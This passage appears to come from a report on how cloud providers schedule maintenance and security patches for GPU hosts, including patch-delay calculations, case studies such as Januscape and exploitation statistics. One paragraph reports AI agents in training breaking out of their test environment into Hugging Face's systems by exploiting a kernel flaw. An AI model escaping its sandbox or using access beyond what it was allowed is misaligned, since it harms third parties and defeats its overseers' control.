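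Customers can also run host maintenance on nodes in groups. Google Cloud's *Perform host maintenance for nodes running training and inference workloads* describes ways to do this, including a parallel method, and explains how to upgrade GKE's own software during the same interruption.

### Blocking upgrades on the customer's side

GKE also upgrades the software on the nodes, which interrupts the programs running there. Customers can temporarily block these upgrades with a "maintenance exclusion". For AI workloads, Google recommends the "no minor or node upgrades" exclusion.

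Google Cloud's *Maintenance windows and exclusions* shows that this exclusion blocks both new minor versions and patches on the nodes. The control plane, the software that manages the cluster, still gets patches but not new minor versions. The exclusion can last until Google stops supporting the cluster's current minor version, whereas one that blocks all upgrades can last at most 90 days.

Google Cloud warns that maintenance exclusions can delay security patches, and it reserves the right to override them for critical vulnerabilities. Customers can upgrade their nodes manually at any time. A customer who follows Google's advice but never upgrades manually could keep running a training job on nodes with known flaws.

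The exclusion doesn't apply to Google's host maintenance, so it can't delay a hypervisor fix or prevent the stop that the fix requires. Since the VMs have to go down anyway, the customer can upgrade the nodes at the same time with little added interruption.

### Who pays for the lost time

Google's guide to managing AI clusters explains how to schedule a stop but does not mention compensation. Large AI developers may negotiate their own terms, which are rarely public. Without such terms, the customer probably bears nearly all the cost of a halted training job.

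Most of the loss occurs on hosts that the provider hasn't stopped. If one of 2,000 hosts goes down, the other 1,999 have nothing to do, but they are still running and the provider can charge for them. A credit for the stopped VM would cover only one two-thousandth of the idle time.

Customers may also have to pay for spare hosts to shorten the halt. When a customer reports a faulty host, Google tries to find another one for some of its large AI machines, including those with H100 GPUs. With Google's rack-scale A4X machines, the customer instead waits for the repair, which usually takes 3 to 14 days. A customer who can't wait that long has to keep some of its reserved A4X hosts idle as spares.

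## Whether security patches reach GPU hosts later, and what that exposes

Stopping a GPU VM is so disruptive for customers that providers leave long gaps between planned stops. A security fix that needs a stop may therefore reach GPU hosts later than hosts the provider can empty by live migration. The delay depends on the maintenance schedule and how readily the provider departs from it.

### How long a fix could wait

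If a provider services each host every T days and installs fixes only then, a host waits T/2 days for a fix on average and T days at most, because a fix can come out at any point between two maintenance events. The table shows these waits for the maintenance intervals that Google publishes for its GPU VMs. The last two columns are based on the assumption that Google spreads the events evenly, so that a fraction t/T of the hosts has the fix after t days.

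| Days between events | Mean wait | Longest wait | Hosts without the fix after 7 days | Hosts without the fix after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 7 days | 14 days | 50% | None |
| 30 | 15 days | 30 days | 77% | None |
| 90 | 45 days | 90 days | 92% | 67% |

The calculation assumes that the provider neither patches hosts in place nor breaks its schedule. Providers often do one or the other, so the table does not predict actual patch dates.

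A provider that keeps to its schedule might take even longer, because Google's 90 days is a minimum. If the gaps vary in length T, a fix is more likely to come out during a long gap than a short one, and the mean wait is the average of T² divided by twice the average of T. For gaps that alternate between 90 and 180 days, the mean wait is 75 days, rather than 67.5 days, which is half the average gap. The provider also has to test the fix before installing it on thousands of hosts.

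Long notice periods can delay fixes, as can long intervals between maintenance events. Google could add a new fix to an event it has already announced. But if it scheduled a separate event with the full 90 days' notice, hosts would wait at least 90 days for the fix unless customers started the maintenance early.

Fixes also overlap. If fixes that need a stop come out at random, at an average rate of r per day, the share of time that a host lacks at least one of them is

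1 − (1 − e^(−rT))/(rT)

With four such fixes a year, a host would be missing at least one of them 36% of the time on the 90-day schedule and 7% of the time on the two-week schedule.

### Fixes that waited for planned maintenance

On 11 August 2026 Google Cloud announced a high-severity flaw in the reference code for the TPM, a component that stores keys and records which software a machine has booted. Google said it would wait for customers' standard and planned maintenance windows to install the fix. The announcement didn't mention GPU VMs. If Google kept to its published intervals, VMs on the two-week schedule had the fix by about 25 August, and the last of those on the 90-day schedule got it on about 9 November.

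Customers can add to the delay. Azure's self-service window typically lasts 35 days, so a customer who waits until the end could get a fix five weeks after one who starts the maintenance immediately.

Before July 2026, the French provider OVHcloud had always patched its hosts slowly, either rebooting them as customers' VMs came and went or live-migrating VMs over a long period (Levrard, 2026, *CVE-2026-53359 (Januscape) patch campaign*). Both methods would work badly for GPU hosts, because a VM that trains one model for three months occupies its host for that whole time, and the provider can't migrate it.

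Akamai, which also rents out VMs, uses software to plan its host updates. In *Keeping a Hypervisor Fleet Up to Date with Minimal Customer Disruption*, Kutlay (2026) describes balancing disruption to customers against spare capacity and finishing on time. In the slides, Kutlay calls the limit on customer impact a "disruption budget". Stopping a GPU VM would use far more of that budget than a brief migration does, so such a scheduler would probably leave GPU hosts until late.

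As Matlack and Gunthorpe agreed, host upgrades end any VMs the provider can't live-migrate. That gives providers a motive to delay upgrades, but it isn't evidence that any have.

### Fixes that providers installed sooner

The response to Januscape, a memory-handling flaw in KVM, is the best evidence against long delays. The flaw had been in Linux for about 16 years and could let someone with full control of a VM crash the host or take it over. Developers merged the fix into the main kernel on 19 June 2026 (Claranet, 2026), and public disclosure followed on 6 July (Ubuntu, *Januscape Linux vulnerability mitigations available*).

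The standard remedy is to install a new host kernel and reboot every hypervisor, according to VirtFusion's *Januscape (CVE-2026-53359)*. Google avoided the reboots by livepatching. On the day of the disclosure, Google Cloud said it was doing this on all the hosts it manages, which on a plain reading includes those with GPUs. Google probably had early warning, because a researcher had already used the flaw in its reward programme for KVM vulnerabilities, as OODA Loop's *New Januscape Linux flaw allows VM escape on Intel, AMD devices* notes.

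DigitalOcean also livepatched most of its hosts. Several hundred ran older kernels, so the company moved VMs off them, upgraded them or wrote a separate patch. It covered every host within eight days of the disclosure, according to Lisko's *Patching at Fleet Scale, Twice*.

OVHcloud, which runs about a million VMs on tens of thousands of hosts, rebooted all of its hosts without waiting for customers to agree and finished on the eleventh day. Levrard says the company rejected livepatching because it requires a kernel setting that makes the host less resistant to attack. Live migration would have taken months, so OVHcloud used it only for certain critical VMs.

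OVHcloud's account also shows what an urgent campaign on GPU hosts might involve. On the first night, about 20 to 30 of 6,000 hosts needed help to come back online because of faulty memory, BIOS settings or network connections. At the same rate, rebooting the 2,000 hosts of a large training job would leave 7 to 10 of them down, and the job could not restart without spares. Forced shutdowns appear to have corrupted data on several VMs, so the company began giving each VM 60 seconds to finish writing.

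OVHcloud tried not to reboot two hosts at once if they held VMs from the same customer project. This protects a service that runs several copies, but it suits a synchronous training job poorly, because the whole job would halt each time one of its hosts rebooted. A provider that used the same procedure for GPU hosts would need to handle training customers separately.

Providers have also moved quickly when a fix could not be applied to a running host. In August 2026 AMD disclosed a weakness in Safe RET, a protection on its processors that stops data leaking between programs with different privileges. DigitalOcean could not livepatch it and had to reboot about 1,600 hosts in 12 regions. AMD had warned DigitalOcean in advance, and Lisko reports that DigitalOcean finished before the weakness became public. DigitalOcean (2026) confirms that it patched all its AMD hosts.

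Lisko also reports no confirmed effect on customers. That would be hard to achieve on hosts with passed-through GPUs, because DigitalOcean could not have live-migrated their VMs before the reboot. The 1,600 hosts may therefore have included few or no GPU hosts.

Google also updates some firmware outside planned maintenance. On the same day as the TPM flaw, Google Cloud announced flaws in the firmware for Intel TDX, which encrypts the memory of some Confidential VMs, and said it had already installed the fixes across its servers. Google doesn't live-migrate VMs that use TDX, so it must have either updated the firmware in place or stopped those VMs first.

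Providers' rules allow this kind of speed. Google Cloud describes its 90-day interval as approximate, and its general maintenance guide allows unscheduled stops for urgent security fixes, usually with much less notice than planned ones. STACKIT similarly rebooted its GPU VMs at short notice in 2025. Crusoe (2026) required every customer in one zone to shut down their VMs in July, with about six days' notice. This was for a network upgrade, but Crusoe could presumably do the same for an urgent security patch.

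### What is known about patch times on GPU hosts

A maintenance schedule does not show when a host was actually patched. Google might install an urgent fix within days on a host with a 90-day schedule, or miss a planned maintenance event. Google, Microsoft and Amazon do not appear to publish how long their GPU hosts take to receive patches, and neither OVHcloud nor DigitalOcean separates GPU hosts from others in its published figures. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether GPU hosts at these companies get fixes later than other hosts.

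The closest thing to a measurement of patch delays on GPU hosts is *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026), which reports tests of 25 specialist AI clouds between April and July 2026. Only a handful had an automated system for tracking security bulletins. Most of the others patched on a fixed cycle of a month or longer, which implies an average wait of at least 15 days. On one cluster, all the software the testers examined was more than two years out of date.

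They also found that some providers had not installed the fix for a flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to GPUs. The flaw let a malicious container take control of its host. NVIDIA had released the fix in 2025 with version 1.17.8, so these providers were at least several months behind.

The inability to live-migrate GPU VMs doesn't explain this delay, because the toolkit is ordinary software that an administrator can normally update without rebooting the machine. If providers are months late with a fix that doesn't require a reboot, their main problem is how they organise patching. The tests covered software that customers can see from inside a cluster, so they reveal little about the hypervisor and firmware underneath.

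The larger providers also had gaps. Azure met the minimum versions for some components, but its NVIDIA driver was too old in the environments Nanos and colleagues tested. A lower-rated provider failed all four checks shown, including the one for network-card firmware.

After a Linux kernel flaw in July 2026, UTHPC's *Newly Disclosed Linux kernel Security Incident* reported that the university's cluster was running again except for a few older GPU machines, which stayed isolated until their upgrade. This is one anecdote about machines that were not VM hosts, and the delay could have had many causes.

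| Flaw | Effect | Dates | Remedy | What is known about GPU hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Januscape (KVM) | A VM can take over its host | Fix merged 19 June 2026; public 6 July | Livepatch, or new kernel and reboot | Google included all the hosts it manages; no completion date |
| Safe RET weakness (AMD processors) | Data can leak between privilege levels | Public in August 2026; DigitalOcean patched before disclosure | Reboot | No separate figures |
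| TPM reference code | Google rates it as high severity | Announced 11 August 2026 | Update during planned maintenance | Up to 90 days' wait if Google kept to its schedule |
| NVIDIA Container Toolkit | A container can take over its machine | Fixed in 2025 | Version 1.17.8 or later | Still unpatched at some GPU clouds in 2026 |

The exposure window for Januscape started on 19 June, when the fix appeared in the kernel's public source code and anyone could study it. The window lasted 25 days at DigitalOcean and about four weeks at OVHcloud. Many of the newest GPU hosts were never at risk because Januscape does not affect Arm processors, which NVIDIA uses in its GB200 racks.

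### How quickly attackers use new flaws

A delay matters only if someone attacks during it. The security firm VulnCheck tracks the time between a flaw's publication and the first evidence of an attack. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) covers 495 flaws that it added to its list of exploited flaws between January and June:

| First evidence of exploitation | Share of the 495 flaws |
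|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days later | 15% |
| 32 to 365 days later | 32% |
| More than a year later | 30% |

The median was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. A host that waits the full 90 days for a fix would still be unpatched when attackers first used just over half of these flaws. With a 14-day wait, the share would be between 23% and 39%. No maintenance schedule could help with the flaws that attackers used before publication.

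Most flaws never lead to a known attack. VulnCheck found about 14 exploited flaws for every 1,000 newly published ones in the first half of 2026. Attackers would start using roughly two to four of those 14 between day 14 and day 90.

These rates do not apply directly to GPU hosts. A third of the exploited flaws were in content management systems, which run websites that anyone on the internet can reach. Exploiting a hypervisor flaw usually requires control of a VM on the host, which makes attacks harder. But a successful attack could expose a very valuable model, and outsiders would be less likely to learn of it. Nobody had reported an attack using Januscape when UW–Madison's *Linux KVM Hypervisor Escape Vulnerability* warned administrators about it, though code that could crash a host was already public.

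Rapid7 and Qualys, which sell security products as VulnCheck does, describe faster attacks. Rapid7's *Accelerating Attack Cycle* (2026) counts 146 newly disclosed flaws of high or critical severity that attackers exploited in 2025, up from 71 the year before. IT Brief New Zealand's *Qualys warns attackers exploit flaws before disclosure* (2026) reports that Qualys puts the average time to exploitation at minus one day, meaning that attacks typically begin before disclosure. That average is hard to compare with VulnCheck's median of 80 days because the two firms study different sets of flaws and an average doesn't show how widely the times vary.

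AI tools have made flaws easier to find, but the number exploited has grown more slowly than the number published. VulnCheck counted 45% more published flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, and 10% more exploited ones. About 200 flaws were exploited within 31 days of publication, close to the figures for 2024 and 2025. Of 1,061 flaws researchers found with AI's help, attackers had used 14, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for flaws in general. VulnCheck warns that these figures could change, because evidence of an attack often appears long after a flaw is published.

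For GPU hosts, the number of fixes may matter more than the number of attacks. Nanos and colleagues found a surge in published flaws in NVIDIA's and AMD's AI software, though they suspect it is due more to heavier use of the software than to AI tools. If the number of fixes that need a stop doubled from four to eight a year, a host on the 90-day schedule would lack at least one of them 56% of the time, up from 36%. Levrard expects more kernel flaws in the coming months and says OVHcloud will have to repeat its emergency procedure.

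CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, is also pushing for faster patching. Its 2026 directive calls for fixes within as little as three days in the most dangerous cases, VulnCheck reports. One criterion is whether attackers are already using the flaw. A provider couldn't meet a three-day deadline through planned maintenance on either of Google's schedules.

### Who could reach an unpatched host

People usually worry that a hypervisor flaw will let one customer's VM break into other customers' VMs on the same host. A VM that uses all eight of a host's GPUs usually leaves no room for another customer. Google Cloud argued similarly in March 2025 that flaws in VMware's hypervisor could affect customers of its VMware service only within their own private clouds, because those customers get dedicated hosts.

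Google's 90-day interval applies mainly to machine types that take up a whole host, such as A3 High with eight GPUs, which partly offsets the risk from the longer wait. VMs with one or two GPUs are more likely to share a host, and most of those are on the two-week schedule.

An attacker might still get in through the customer's own VM, for example by stealing an employee's password. The attacker could then read any model weights in that VM without breaking out of it. Breaking out would let them hide from the customer's monitoring, tamper with firmware or try to reach the provider's internal systems. A late hypervisor patch therefore raises the risk to other customers more than it raises the risk to the weights already in that VM.

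The intruder could also be an AI model. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Nanos and colleagues, the agents gained higher privileges partly by exploiting a recent Linux kernel flaw that was already public. They did not attack a cloud provider's hypervisor. But developers routinely let models run code on GPU machines during training, so even a customer with sole use of a host can't assume that everything running on it is trustworthy.

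A customer who rents a bare-metal server may get a BlueField offload card that an earlier customer tampered with. The card stores its own software, so changes to it survive when the provider reinstalls the host's operating system. NVIDIA's default settings treat the host's administrator as trusted, who on such a server is the customer. A missing firmware fix makes tampering easier. Nanos and colleagues checked only a handful of providers for this problem and found at least one host where a customer could reach the card's processors. The provider should restrict that access and reinstall the card's software and firmware between customers.

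Having a whole host also doesn't protect against an attack through the management network, which connects the hosts' management controllers. Someone who controls one of these controllers can affect the host from below the hypervisor. Nanos and colleagues found that some providers' management networks were open to customers, and could see information about other customers through them.

These controllers are among the easier parts to patch. A provider has little excuse for delaying a fix on a DGX B200 until the next planned stop, because the VM keeps running during the update. The same update stops the VM on a GB200 rack, so a provider that delays it there should at least keep customers off the management network.

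According to Nanos and colleagues, frontier AI developers rent bare-metal clusters and usually give the provider only read access. These clusters don't run the provider's hypervisor, so late hypervisor patches don't affect the developers, but late firmware patches matter more.

### Ways to shorten the wait

A provider could hold extra maintenance events for security fixes alone and keep routine work on the 90-day schedule. The cost is small if the provider stops all of a job's hosts together. In the earlier example, a grouped stop of 16,000 GPUs for a firmware update cost about $95,000. Four extra stops a year would cost about $380,000, or 0.07% of the GPUs' $526 million annual rent. A stop every two weeks would cost about $2.5 million, or 0.5%, and would cut the mean wait for a fix from 45 days to 7.

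These figures assume that hosts are stopped in groups; stopping them one at a time would cost about $30 million per round. Frequent security maintenance is therefore practical for large training jobs only where the provider lets customers coordinate it, as Google does with reserved hosts.

Spare capacity also shortens the wait. With 100 spare hosts, patching the job's 2,000 hosts in 20 waves could take less than a day and a half and halt the job for about 5 hours in total. The spares would also replace hosts that fail to restart. But customers pay for this capacity all year and only occasionally use it for urgent patches.

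Early warning allows earlier patching with much less disruption. Suppose a provider receives a fix E days before public disclosure and starts installing it during planned maintenance, which takes T days to reach every host. If E is less than T, a fraction 1 − E/T of its hosts is still unpatched at disclosure, and the last host gets the fix T − E days later. For Januscape, E was at most 17 days for a provider that began when the fix entered the kernel. With the full 17 days, 81% of hosts on a 90-day schedule would still have been unpatched on 6 July, but all hosts on a two-week schedule would have had the fix.

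With 90 days' warning, even the 90-day maintenance schedule would be fast enough to patch hosts before a flaw becomes public. Nanos and colleagues describe 90 days as the standard period for keeping a reported flaw secret, but the vendor spends part of that time writing the fix, which leaves clouds less than 90 days to install it. They recommend that GPU clouds join NVIDIA's early-warning programme. DigitalOcean's reboots for Safe RET show how useful early warning is for fixes that require downtime. Such warning doesn't protect hosts if attackers find the flaw first.

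Cloud contracts could set a deadline for patches, such as 14 days for critical fixes. For the provider to meet that deadline, the customer would have to accept the resulting stops and give up the right to postpone them. EGI, a federation of research computing centres, has set a deadline by rule. Its *Linux kernel “Januscape” vulnerability* (2026) gave sites eight days to patch their machines, apply a workaround or switch off the affected services. Sites that failed to act risked suspension.

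Large AI developers are in a good position to ask for such terms. Nanos and colleagues say security chiefs at new AI companies increasingly take part in negotiations with providers. A researcher renting one GPU has no such influence and depends on the provider's standard terms.

Publishing patch dates would make it possible to check any of these promises. Google already publishes them for some services. In October 2026, Google Cloud disclosed an authorisation flaw in Compute Engine, its VM service, and said it had fixed the flaw on 31 August. But its bulletins on the KVM flaws give no completion date and no breakdown by machine type.

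In a Google Cloud community thread, *Missing Processor MMIO Stale Data mitigation on GCP VMs*, a customer asked for formal confirmation that the host had a processor fix, because a security audit required it. The accepted answer pointed to general white papers on Google's security. Cloudflare, which runs its own large server network, is more open and has published an account of how it reboots servers to roll out kernel patches.

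Publishing patching progress too early would help attackers. During its Januscape campaign, OVHcloud at first chose not to use a public status page because it would have shown which regions were still unpatched. A provider could avoid this risk by waiting until it had patched every host, then publishing the date the last host of each machine type received the fix.
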